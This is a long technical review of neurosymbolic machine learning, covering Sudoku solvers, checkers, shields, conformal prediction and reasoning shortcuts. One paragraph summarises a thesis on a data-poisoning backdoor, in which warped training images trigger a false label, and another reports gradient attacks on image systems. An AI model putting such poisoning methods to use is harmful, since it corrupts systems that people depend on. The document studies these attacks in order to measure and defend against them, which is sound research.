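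SPL avoids this distortion because it rescales the probabilities of complete assignments. Doing the same for a language model would require the probability that each beginning leads to a permitted ending, and there are far too many possible endings to sum over. Ctrl-G, which Konathala and colleagues cite as an application of the same principle to language, estimates these probabilities with a smaller and simpler model. The estimate affects how natural and probable the answer is, while a separate check on the permitted sequences enforces the format.

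## Solvers and checkers that depend on a fallible network

A constraint layer edits the network's scores, but another common design leaves them unchanged and runs a separate symbolic program alongside the network. In some systems the network reads the raw input and a solver works out the answer from that reading. In others the network proposes a complete answer and a checker accepts or rejects it.

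### Reading with a network, solving with logic

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) describes a system that solves Sudoku puzzles from pictures. For each of the 81 cells, a network gives ten probabilities, one for "empty" and one for each digit. The rest of the system is an answer set program, in which a programmer states what counts as a valid answer and a solver searches for one. This program requires every cell to end up with exactly one digit and forbids repeats in any row, column or box. A reading of the picture assigns one of the ten values to each cell, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those values. The solver can therefore discard readings that break the rules and keep the most probable of the rest.

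The rules correct some of the network's mistakes. If the network cannot tell whether a digit is a 1 or a 2, and the row already has a 1, the digit must be a 2. The table shows the percentage of test boards that the system read without a mistake.

| Training images | Network alone | With the rules against repeats | Also requiring a solution to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
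| 23 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network needed few training images partly because the task is easy. One program generated all the boards, so the network did not have to read handwriting, and each image supplied 81 labelled cells, or 2,025 for 25 images. Still, keeping the rules separate from the network has a clear advantage when the rules change. For a variant that forbids equal digits a knight's move apart, Yang and colleagues added one rule and kept the network.

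### Proposing and checking

Kong and colleagues recommend a loop for systems in which the network proposes whole answers. The checker tests each answer, and the system returns the first one that passes. When an answer fails, the checker reports what is wrong, for example that two cells in row 3 both contain a 5, and the network generates another answer with this report as extra input. After a fixed number of failures, a symbolic solver takes over.

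The loop can end only with a proposal that passed the check or with the solver's answer, so if the checker and the solver are both sound, every output satisfies the rules, however bad the network is. But this guarantee assumes that the solver can work on the original input. If the input is a photograph, a network has to read it first, and the guarantee again depends on the network reading it correctly.

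The design suits problems where checking is much easier than solving. To check a finished Sudoku, a program looks at the nine cells in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. To solve one, it may have to search a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Many scheduling and routing problems are also easier to check than to solve, but some questions about them are hard to check too. A program can easily check that a delivery route meets all its deadlines, but checking that no shorter route exists is usually hard.

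This loop saves time only where the solver is slow, so ordinary Sudoku is an odd choice for showing its speed. Kong and colleagues report that a check takes less than a microsecond and the network about 10 milliseconds, while the fallback solver, Tdoku, needs only about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles. The solver is more than 200 times faster than the network, so anyone who already has the digits in typed form would save time by skipping the network.

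A designer has to decide what follows a rejection, and the right choice depends on the application:

- **Retry.** On a routing problem with 100 stops and time windows, a plain neural solver produced impossible routes 38.22% of the time. CaR, which repairs its routes over as many as ten rounds, reduced this to 0.03%. That is still not zero, so a system that must never fail needs something after the last retry.
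- **Fall back.** A solver can supply the answer, or the system can switch to a safe default, such as braking.
- **Give no answer.** BFS-Prover-V2, a system for mathematical proofs, has the proof checker Lean test every step. It proved 95.08% of the problems in the miniF2F collection and returned no proof for the others.

Retrying can also let more wrong answers through when the checker misses some errors. Suppose a network's proposals are right 60% of the time, wrong but acceptable to the checker 10% of the time, and rejected 30% of the time. If the network makes independent attempts until one passes, the chance of ending with a wrong answer that passed rises from 10% to 10/70, or about 14%. Software tests are this kind of checker, because a program can pass every test and still have a bug. Kong and colleagues cite a method called Reflexion, which raised GPT-4's score on a set of programming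 tasks from 80% to 91% by having it write and run its own tests. They list the 91% as a certified rate, but passing tests that the model wrote itself guarantees very little about whether a program is correct.

The checking procedure in their appendix also has a gap. It confirms that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, but doesn't compare the grid with the digits given in the puzzle. A network that returned the same valid grid for every puzzle would pass every time. Fixing this takes one more comparison per given digit, which the designer has to remember to include.

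The check must also be impossible to skip. Many language models can call a solver as a tool, but Kong and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because models sometimes answer without calling the tool or ignore a correct result. They therefore want the surrounding software, not the model, to decide when the check runs and whether an answer goes out.

### Shields

A shield is a checker for a system that acts over time, such as a robot or a car. It sits between the controller and the motors, checks each proposed action, and replaces any it does not allow.

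A shield has to block actions that make a later rule violation unavoidable, as well as those that break a rule immediately. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If a red light is 30 metres ahead, no action will stop the car from running it. The shield therefore needs a model of how the world responds to actions. Its designer uses the model to compute a set of safe states. Each safe state has at least one action that leads to another safe state, and the shield blocks any action that would leave the set. If the car starts in a safe state and the model is right, it never runs a red light.

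The guarantee also depends on the shield receiving the car's correct state. Suppose the shield makes a decision once a second. The car travels 20 metres in that time and needs 40 to stop, so the shield should let it keep its speed only if the light is at least 60 metres away. If the light is 55 metres away but a neural network estimates 62, the shield lets the car continue, and a second later the car is 35 metres from the light and can't stop in time. A wrong model of the car's braking has the same effect, since on a wet road the car might need 80 metres to stop. Designers can build in a margin for error, but it has to cover the worst error, not just the typical one.

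### The argument from Sudoku

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kong and colleagues argue that designers should choose symbolic integration over pure learning when the problem has strict rules that people can write down, checking an answer takes little work compared with finding one, and breaking the rules has serious consequences.

Sudoku is their main evidence because giving fewer digits makes a puzzle harder without changing the rules. SATNet almost completely failed when the number of given digits fell from 31–42 to 17–34. AKOrN, a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators, solved 89.5% of these harder puzzles. It ran 128 steps from each of 4,096 random starting points and chose among the results by a vote. AKOrN's developers measured both systems on the harder puzzles. As with CASPER's boards, every wrong answer must break a rule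 or contradict a given digit, so AKOrN's violation rate was about 10.5%. NeurASP's violation rate was zero when measured against the digits it perceived.

One objection is that these systems did different tasks. A programmer gave NeurASP the rules, and it used its 25 images only to learn to read digits. RRN, a purely neural solver, received the digits as symbols and used 216,000 puzzles to learn how to solve them. Kong and colleagues answer that this difference is the "mechanism of action", because writing the rules down turns a reasoning problem into a perception problem, which takes far less data.

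That is a good answer for a designer who knows the rules and wants a working system, but the test under distribution shift is still not a fair one. Fewer given digits make a puzzle harder to solve but no harder to read, so the shift tests only the step that NeurASP leaves to its solver. A fairer test would also change the typeface or switch to handwriting, which NeurASP's 100% does not cover.

The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its measurements. Kong and colleagues cite a theorem as showing that a network approximating any computable function must get some inputs wrong. This is false as a general claim, because a single artificial neuron can compute "and" correctly for every pair of true-or-false inputs. Their efficiency argument is better. Even a network that obeyed the rules 99.99% of the time would benefit from a check that takes under a microsecond, which is a reason to keep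 the check even though some researchers expect larger networks to close the gap by themselves.

### Whether a neural solver has met the criterion

Kong and colleagues say their position would be refuted if a purely neural system violated the rules less than 1% of the time on a preregistered benchmark with a distribution shift. The system must not call a solver or checker while running, and its architecture must not enforce the rules.

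Several systems have come close in 2026. *C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) changed only AKOrN's vote, choosing the candidate with the highest average confidence over the cells. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of small identical networks that each see only the neighbouring cells. A single run solved 66.1% of the harder puzzles, and choosing the most confident of 2,048 runs raised this to 98.5%. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to recover solutions from random noise and let it run for up to 10,000 steps. The table also includes a transformer from *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025).

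| System | Trained on | Tested on | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN, original vote | 31–42 given digits | 17–34 given digits | 89.5% |
| AKOrN, confidence vote | 31–42 given digits | 17–34 given digits | 94.4% |
| Cellular automaton | at least 31 given digits | as few as 17 given digits | 98.5% |
| Transformer | randomly generated puzzles | 3 million puzzles from Kaggle | 98.9% |
| Diffusion-trained network | Sudoku-Extreme | other puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme | 99.90% |
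| Cellular automaton | 9 × 9 mazes | 201 × 201 mazes | 100.0% |

The best of these results misses the threshold by half a percentage point on the Sudoku shift that Kong and colleagues chose. The diffusion-trained network meets it easily, but its training and test puzzles come from the same benchmark, so there was no shift. Its designers also let each cell exchange information only with cells in its own row, column and box. This builds in which cells affect each other, but not the rule that their digits must differ.

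*Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) reports that a network trained on Sudoku-Extreme solved all but one of the puzzles in a Kaggle collection it had not seen before. That is a failure rate below 1% if the collection has more than a hundred puzzles. However, the Kaggle puzzles were much easier than the training puzzles, and the position paper is about shifts that make a task harder.

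The maze result is the best candidate for a refutation. Etcheverry and colleagues trained on small mazes and tested on 1,000 mazes about 500 times larger. If none of 1,000 random mazes fails, the true failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. One objection is that the design stops information from passing through walls, which builds part of the task into the architecture. Another is that nobody preregistered the benchmark, but this objection would also apply to the Sudoku test by Kong and colleagues, which they call preregistered without citing a registration. If it is enough for a benchmark to have existed before the system, the maze result arguably meets the criterion.

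This would hardly damage the case for checkers, because a failure rate describes a collection of answers and a checker tests each one. Kong and colleagues make this point themselves, so their criterion tests a claim about how well networks generalise rather than their central claim about certification. The two approaches also combine well. A system with 2,048 candidate boards could return any board that passes a full check instead of the one with the highest confidence, and for a proper Sudoku that board would always be correct.

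### How misreadings pass through sound logic

Small reading errors add up quickly when an answer depends on many symbols. If a network reads each digit correctly with probability 0.995 and its errors are independent, it reads n digits without a mistake with probability 0.995ⁿ.

| Task | Digits to read | No mistakes at 99.5% per digit | Accuracy per digit needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with 36 given digits | 36 | 83% | 99.97% |
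| Sudoku, counting empty cells as well | 81 | 67% | 99.99% |
| Sum of 256 digits | 256 | 28% | 99.996% |

At 99% accuracy per digit, the formula predicts that 85% of totals will be right with 16 digits and 7.6% with 256, close to CASPER's measured 84.0% and 7.8%. In other settings, errors often cluster, for instance because one photograph is blurred. With the same accuracy per digit, clustering means that more boards have no mistakes, but the others have more mistakes each.

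A solver can expose some of the network's misreadings but not others. Suppose a Sudoku row shows the digits 1 to 8 and one empty cell. If the network misreads the 7 as a 1, the row contains two 1s and the puzzle has no solution. If it misreads the 7 as a 9, the row has no repeated digit, and the solver puts a 7 in the empty cell unless digits elsewhere on the board prevent it. The finished row then satisfies every rule, but two of its digits are wrong.

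Whether a misread digit makes the puzzle unsatisfiable or produces a wrong solution depends on how much redundant information the puzzle contains. If the other given digits determine a cell's digit, any misreading of that cell contradicts them, and the solver reports that the puzzle is unsatisfiable. If the digit is essential, removing it allows additional solutions, all with a different digit in that cell. At least one misreading therefore gives a board with a valid but wrong solution. No Sudoku with fewer than 17 given digits has a unique solution, so every digit in a proper 17-digit puzzle is essential. Such a puzzle gives the network fewer digits to misread, but the solver has less chance of catching a mistake. It can catch a few more mistakes by looking for a second solution, since a proper puzzle has only one.

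Addition has no redundancy. If the network reads 3 + 5 as 8 + 5, the program returns 13 without violating any rule. An invoice is safer because it lists a total as well as the separate amounts, so if one number is misread, the amounts usually won't add up to the total.

The NeurASP experiments show how many errors can go undetected. With 15 training images, NeurASP read 71% of boards correctly and solved exactly those. Its solver returns only grids that obey the rules, so its answers to the other 29% were valid solutions to misread puzzles. When the most probable reading is impossible, NeurASP moves on to the next most probable one, which improves accuracy but hides that the first reading failed. A system for prescriptions might do better to stop and ask a person to read the handwriting.

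### Noise, attacks and a visible shortcut

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a symbolic program makes a system more reliable when its input is damaged. It compares systems built in Scallop, the language that can keep only the k most probable proofs of each result, with purely neural systems that used the same type of network to read images or sound. The neural systems had to learn the final step, such as addition, from examples.

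The researchers damaged the inputs either with ordinary corruptions, such as fog, blur and rotation, or with projected gradient descent attacks that had full access to both the network and the program. For most of the image tasks, an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results for k = 3. Each cell shows the neural system first and Scallop second, and "Lost" means the share of the original accuracy that was lost.

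| Task | Accuracy | Lost to attack | Lost to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 handwritten digits | 97.5% / 97.8% | 18.1% / 6.6% | 48.3% / 35.3% |
| Add 5 handwritten digits | 28.3% / 96.3% | 99.1% / 10.4% | 58.4% / 47.9% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5% / 98.1% | 31.4% / 9.0% | 27.8% / 14.5% |
| Classify photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% / 71.3% | 97.2% / 94.3% | 19.6% / 18.7% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% / 81.8% | 60.0% / 70.5% | 30.2% / 29.7% |
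| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 72.6% / 73.4% | 71.3% / 99.0% | not reported |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% / 84.8% | 66.4% / 86.9% | not reported |

Symbolic reasoning helped in the tasks built on arithmetic. The counting task is the fairest comparison because both systems were about equally accurate before the attack. Scallop lost less than a third as much accuracy as the neural system, probably because an attacker can fool both the digit reader and a learned counting step, while a program always counts correctly. The result for adding five digits is weaker evidence, though it looks more impressive, because the neural system had hardly learned the task. Scallop also lost nearly half its accuracy on that task to corruption, even though it adds perfectly, because one misread digit makes the sum wrong.

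In the other tasks, the program connected concepts to classes, for example by listing which kinds of object have wheels. This gave little or no protection. On CIFAR-10, Scallop lost slightly less of its accuracy to corruption than the neural system did, but it was less accurate both before and after, classifying about 58% of corrupted photographs correctly compared with the neural system's 62%. For leaves and speech, attacks damaged Scallop more than the neural system.

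In the path task, the network learned a shortcut. The program was supposed to receive the positions of the dots and of the line segments between them. When Richards and colleagues plotted the concepts it actually received, they found the same pattern in the same part of every image, with a single dot that the network switched on or off to signal its answer. The concepts were unrelated to the real dots and lines, yet accuracy matched that of the neural system until the attack removed 99% of it.

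The researchers see a link between the shortcut and the vulnerability, which is plausible because an attacker who can flip one dot can flip the answer. However, they did not test a version without the shortcut, and the leaf and speech systems were also easier to attack than their neural counterparts, although the study reports no shortcut in them. The clearer benefit of the neurosymbolic system is that the researchers could see the problem by inspecting its concepts, which a purely neural system does not provide.

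An attacker can also tamper with the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, a bachelor's thesis by Hamar (2025), tests such an attack on a network that learns to list the attributes of animals from photographs. The attack slightly warped some training images and labeled them with the attributes of an impossible creature, with both hooves and flippers, so that the trained network would report this creature whenever it saw the same warping. Hamar added rules to training through the semantic loss. The attack remained highly successful when the rules were taken automatically from correlations or implications in the data. Only a smaller set of about 300 rules, which Hamar had filtered and checked by hand, clearly weakened it, and poisoning more images overcame even those.

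Richards and colleagues also measured calibration, the agreement between a system's confidence and its accuracy. Good calibration makes it possible to identify uncertain cases and refer them to a person. On the digit tasks where both systems were accurate, the neural system and Scallop had about the same average gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 12.7 percentage points for the neural system and 16.4 for Scallop, and on speech it was 4.7 and 8.4. Scallop's worst gap at any level of confidence was also larger in most tasks, partly because the scores it computes from a limited number of proofs need not add up to 1. Passing scores through a logic program therefore does not by itself make a threshold such as "act only above 95% confidence" trustworthy.

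### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It doesn't require the network's scores to be calibrated. A designer who wants the right answer in the set at least 90% of the time can proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer, so that a high score means a bad miss.
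3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new input, include every answer whose score is at most 0.85, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

The guarantee depends on the new example coming from the same source as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the old scores. In general, with n old examples and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the sets will then be large.

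Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, propose several ways to combine this method with logical rules. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, build one set for the concepts and another for the final answer, then use the rules to remove values in either set that are inconsistent with the other. Suppose a system adds two handwritten digits. Its concept sets contain 3 and 8 for the first digit and only 5 for the second, so the possible sums are 8 and 13. Its answer set contains 8 and 9. The only sum in both lists is 8, which leaves 3 and 5 as the digits.

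If the rules are right and both original sets contain the truth, this step never removes a correct answer. So if each set misses the truth at most 5% of the time, the correct digits and the correct sum are both kept at least 90% of the time. Incomplete rules weaken the guarantee. For answers derived from a concept set with 95% coverage, Bortolotti and colleagues multiply the 95% by the probability that the rules lead from the right concepts to the right answer. If a driving system's rules ignore pedestrians and give the wrong action in a tenth of the cases where the concepts are right, the guaranteed coverage falls to 85.5%.

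The number of concepts matters here as much as it does for misreadings. To cover all 36 digits of a Sudoku at once with 90% probability, the simplest method divides the permitted 10% error equally among them, which leaves each digit an error rate of 0.1/36, or about 0.28%. The designer then needs at least 359 labelled examples for each position, because with fewer the method can guarantee this coverage only by including every possible digit. For 256 digits, the minimum is 2,559. Bortolotti and colleagues also offer a version that avoids dividing the error by using e-values, a different measure of statistical evidence.

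The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the labelled examples and the new one would be equally likely in any order. This assumption fails under distribution shift, or when an attacker chooses inputs to fool the network. For example, if a car's designers collected their labelled examples in summer, the guarantee does not apply when the car drives in snow.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 90% of pictures show clear weather and 10% show fog, a system could include the right answer for 95% of the clear pictures and only 45% of the foggy ones and still reach 90% overall. To extend the guarantee to the concepts, designers need examples with labelled concepts, which many datasets lack. Such labels give some protection against shortcuts like the one in the path task, because a network that usually gives a concept the wrong meaning also gives the true value a low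 probability, which raises the cut-off and makes the sets noticeably large.

Sometimes the concept set and the answer set have nothing in common, which leaves the system with no answer. If the rules are correct and each set misses at most 5% of the time, this should happen for no more than 10% of inputs. Engineers can count these cases without new labels, and a higher rate over many inputs is a sign that the rules are wrong or that the inputs no longer resemble the labelled examples.

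## When symbols do not mean what their names say

In a reasoning shortcut, the network gives a concept the wrong meaning, but the rules still turn the wrong concepts into the right answers, so the training loss does not correct the mistake. Ordinary misreadings lower a system's accuracy, so engineers can find them by comparing its answers with the labels, but this check misses reasoning shortcuts. Shortcuts can occur whenever a system learns its concepts from final answers alone, which is common because labeling every concept is expensive.

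### Wrong digits, right sums

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pairs of handwritten digits: a 4 and a 5, labeled 9, and a 3 and a 2, labeled 5. One network reads each image separately, and a program adds the results. The network could learn the intended digits, but it could also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The sums would still match the labels (3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5), so the training loss would be zero with every digit wrong. The mistake shows only on new pairs. Given a 4 and a 2, the system would add 3 and 4 and answer 7 instead of 6.

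Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit this training set, and 59 of them are wrong. Training on several kinds of label at once, known as multi-task learning, reduces the number:

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

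Marconato and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum and the product together leave only the intended reading. Swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 2 and 3.

Adding more pairs can help as much as adding more kinds of label. If the training set also includes two 5s with the label 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the label 8, the two 5s determine the value assigned to 5, and the other sums then determine the values assigned to 3, 4 and 2.

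### Pedestrians reported as red lights

In the driving version, the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network can therefore report "red light" when it sees a pedestrian, and the car will still stop. This mislabeling fits the training set as well as the correct labeling does, even if the set includes every combination of pedestrians and lights.

The harm comes when a new rule treats the two concepts differently. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network, and in an emergency it may drive on unless there is a pedestrian.

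| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | red light | stop | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | go (wrong) |
| Both | red light | stop | go (wrong) |
| Neither | neither | go | go |

The new rule is sensible and the system applies it correctly, but the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. The shortcut also makes the system's explanations wrong, because it would attribute an ordinary stop to a red light that isn't there.

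Some shortcuts do no harm as long as the task stays the same. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. An agent that mixes up the two names plays just as well, and fails only if a later task requires a specific one. Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts don't matter to someone who needs only accurate labels on familiar data.

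### Counting the shortcuts

The systems in these examples have two parts. The concept extractor is the network, which turns a picture into probabilities for the concepts. The inference layer, β, applies the rules to the concepts and produces a label. A remapping, α, describes what the network has learned: for each combination g of true concepts, α(g) is the combination the network reports. If the network has learned the intended meanings, α(g) = g for every g. A reasoning shortcut is any other remapping that keeps the labels correct:

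β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

A shortcut is deterministic if the network always reports the same concepts for the same g. The number of deterministic shortcuts is the number of remappings that meet this condition, minus one for the intended meaning.

Shortcuts are easy to count if the training data covers every combination and the network can learn any remapping. If M combinations lead to the same label, the network can report each of them as any of the M, which gives M<sup>M</sup> possibilities for that label. Multiplying the possibilities for all the labels gives the total number of remappings that fit the data. In the driving example, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so 1 × 3³ = 27 remappings fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.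 For the sum of two digits from 0 to 9, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁸.

Using one network to read each digit separately removes all 5 × 10⁷⁸ of those shortcuts, provided the training data covers all pairs. Two 0s must then add up to 0, two 1s to 2 and so on, which leaves only the correct reading of each digit. When the task is to decide whether two binary digits differ, the same design leaves exactly one shortcut, swapping 0 and 1, which 11 of 20 networks learned in the experiment by van Krieken and colleagues.

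The count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the remappings the network can learn, so a remedy has to change at least one of these. For larger tasks, the tool countrss translates the condition into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. The tool assumes that the network processes each object separately.

### What label accuracy can and cannot prove

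In 2024 Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues proved that a network can have a label loss of zero and an unlimited concept loss. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true concepts, so it is infinite when that probability is zero. Their theorem, which Marconato and colleagues restate, applies when some label in the training data is compatible with more than one combination of concepts and the network can learn any mapping. It rules out any general guarantee based on labels alone, however much data there is, though it doesn't show that training will find such a network.

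A guarantee is possible under stronger conditions. Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that a system which fits the labels perfectly has learned the true concepts if:

- each picture determines its true concepts, and the rules correctly derive a single label from them;
- the number of deterministic shortcuts is zero;
- dividing its probability between concept combinations with different labels always makes the system less confident of its answer.

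Systems that add up probabilities, such as DeepProbLog, and some fuzzy logics meet the last condition. The first condition fails in fog, because a picture may no longer show whether the light is red. The theorem also assumes unlimited data.

In 2023, Kaifu Wang and colleagues obtained a result for finite data that covers tasks in which one network reads k inputs separately. It requires that k copies of one value never give the same label as k copies of another. Addition meets this requirement, since two 4s add up to 8 and two 7s to 14. Deciding whether two digits differ does not meet it, since two 0s and two 1s are both labeled "the same".

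If the network reads 4 as 7 in a share p of all images, a share of about p² of the pairs contain this mistake twice and get the wrong sum. The concept error is therefore at most about the square root of the label error, or the kth root for k inputs. Ignoring constant factors, a label error of 0.01% limits the concept error to 1% for pairs but only to 10% for groups of four. The proof requires a number of training examples that grows at least as fast as 1/ε<sup>k</sup>, where ε is the permitted concept error. It also requires repeated digits in the data, which the training set with two pairs lacked.

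### Checking the rules before training

Engineers can look for shortcuts before they train the network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the meanings of a network's outputs as unknowns and the rules as constraints on them. If only the intended meanings satisfy the constraints, the task has no shortcuts.

In their first example, four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The clues are that the first and fourth add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight one-to-one assignments fit these clues, but only one is intended. The other seven are shortcuts, including the one that swaps 1 and 2.

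A quick test for shortcuts is to swap two values in a solution and check whether the result is also a solution. A task passes if no swap produces another solution. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts always passes, but a task with shortcuts can pass too. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the clues require only that each value follows the one before, with 0 following 2. Then (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, although no swap of two values turns one into another.

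Their exact test uses an answer set solver to confirm that the intended meanings fit the clues and then search for any other meanings that also fit. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so an alternative solution is easy to verify, but showing that none exists may take exponential time. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it about as hard as weighted model counting.

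To repair a task, their algorithm takes any shortcut, picks an output whose meaning is wrong in it, fixes that output to its intended meaning, and repeats. In the example with four outputs, fixing the second as 1 leaves two solutions, and fixing the first as 0 leaves one. Choosing the smallest set of fixes from a list of candidates is NP-hard. The table gives results for eight benchmark tasks, with the search limited to 10,000 solutions. It shows the fixes needed when several outputs may share a meaning.

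| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Fixes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two digits differ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (four sums) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (selected sums) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (equations) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (shapes and colours) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (objects in a scene) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
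| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the algorithm had to fix every output, so the repair amounted to stating what each concept means. Someone then has to teach the network those meanings, usually with labelled examples. The two failures are puzzling because the algorithm should never need more fixes than there are outputs, since no remaining shortcut can differ on an output it has already fixed. Takemura and colleagues attribute the SDD-OIA failure to how hard it is to find a smallest repair, but their algorithm doesn't look for a smallest one. For the last four tasks they used only two to eight made-up examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

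### When training misses the only solution

MNIST-Half has no shortcuts if each digit must have a different meaning, but an ordinary network can give two digits the same meaning. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* shows the effect of this on MNIST-Half, where the training data contains only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the network can only answer with digits from 0 to 4, three readings fit these sums, and the two wrong ones misread every 2, 3 and 4. For example, the network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

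The paper introduces MatLP, a method that represents each rule as a row of a matrix with a column for every statement and its negation. When a rule fails, the gradient goes directly to the outputs involved. The table shows the percentage of digits read correctly as the researchers added sums.

| System | Four sums | Plus 0 + 2 | Plus 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatLP | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
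| NeurASP, every valid pair listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, general rule for addition | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

About 41% of the test images are 0s and 1s, so a network that reads only those correctly gets 41% accuracy. MatLP and NeurASP had apparently learned one of the two shortcuts.

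The sum 0 + 2 = 2 eliminates both alternative readings, but this did not always help NeurASP, which reached 97.4% or stayed at 41.1% depending on how the programmer had written the same rules. A proof that only one reading fits therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Shortcuts don't explain the lowest scores in the table, although the paper also attributes those to them. Any way of reading the images that gives the right sums has to get 0 and 1 right, so a system below 41% hasn't solved even the training task. A network that labels every image 0 gets an accuracy of 19.1%.

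MatLP did better in the paper's experiment with rotated digits. It recognised 92.3% of the digits that the rule was meant to teach, while NeurASP and the semantic loss recognised none. DeepStochLog, an older system, recognised 97.7%.

### What the other remedies achieve

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the training data contains only some pairs of digits:

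- **Reconstruction.** A second network has to redraw the image from the concepts. This discourages the system from giving two digits the same name, but not from swapping their names.
- **Entropy.** An extra term in the loss rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often.
- **Concept labels.** The researchers labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training data.
- **Prototypes.** The network turns each image into a point in space, and the labelled images of a digit have an average position, its prototype. The probability that a new image shows that digit is proportional to e<sup>−d²</sup>, where d is the distance to the prototype. The researchers labelled one image per digit.

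The table shows F1 scores for the concepts, in per cent. The score falls when a system misses a concept or wrongly reports one.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |
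| Prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Ten labelled images worked about as well as the best combination of the older remedies for two of the systems, and far better for the semantic loss. Pretraining an ordinary DeepProbLog network on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies gave only 55%, so the labels alone do not explain the improvement. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled example per concept.

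Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that a single labelled example of a concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every picture in which it occurs, provided that all images of the same concept lie nearest to the same prototype. Tidy digits come close to meeting this assumption, but street scenes do not. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images from BDD-OIA, a benchmark of real dashcam images, the F1 score rose only from 8% to 16%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, although the network used a wider range of concept combinations. Leaving some concepts without labelled examples also hurt performance. On a task with shapes and colours, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42% when two had none.

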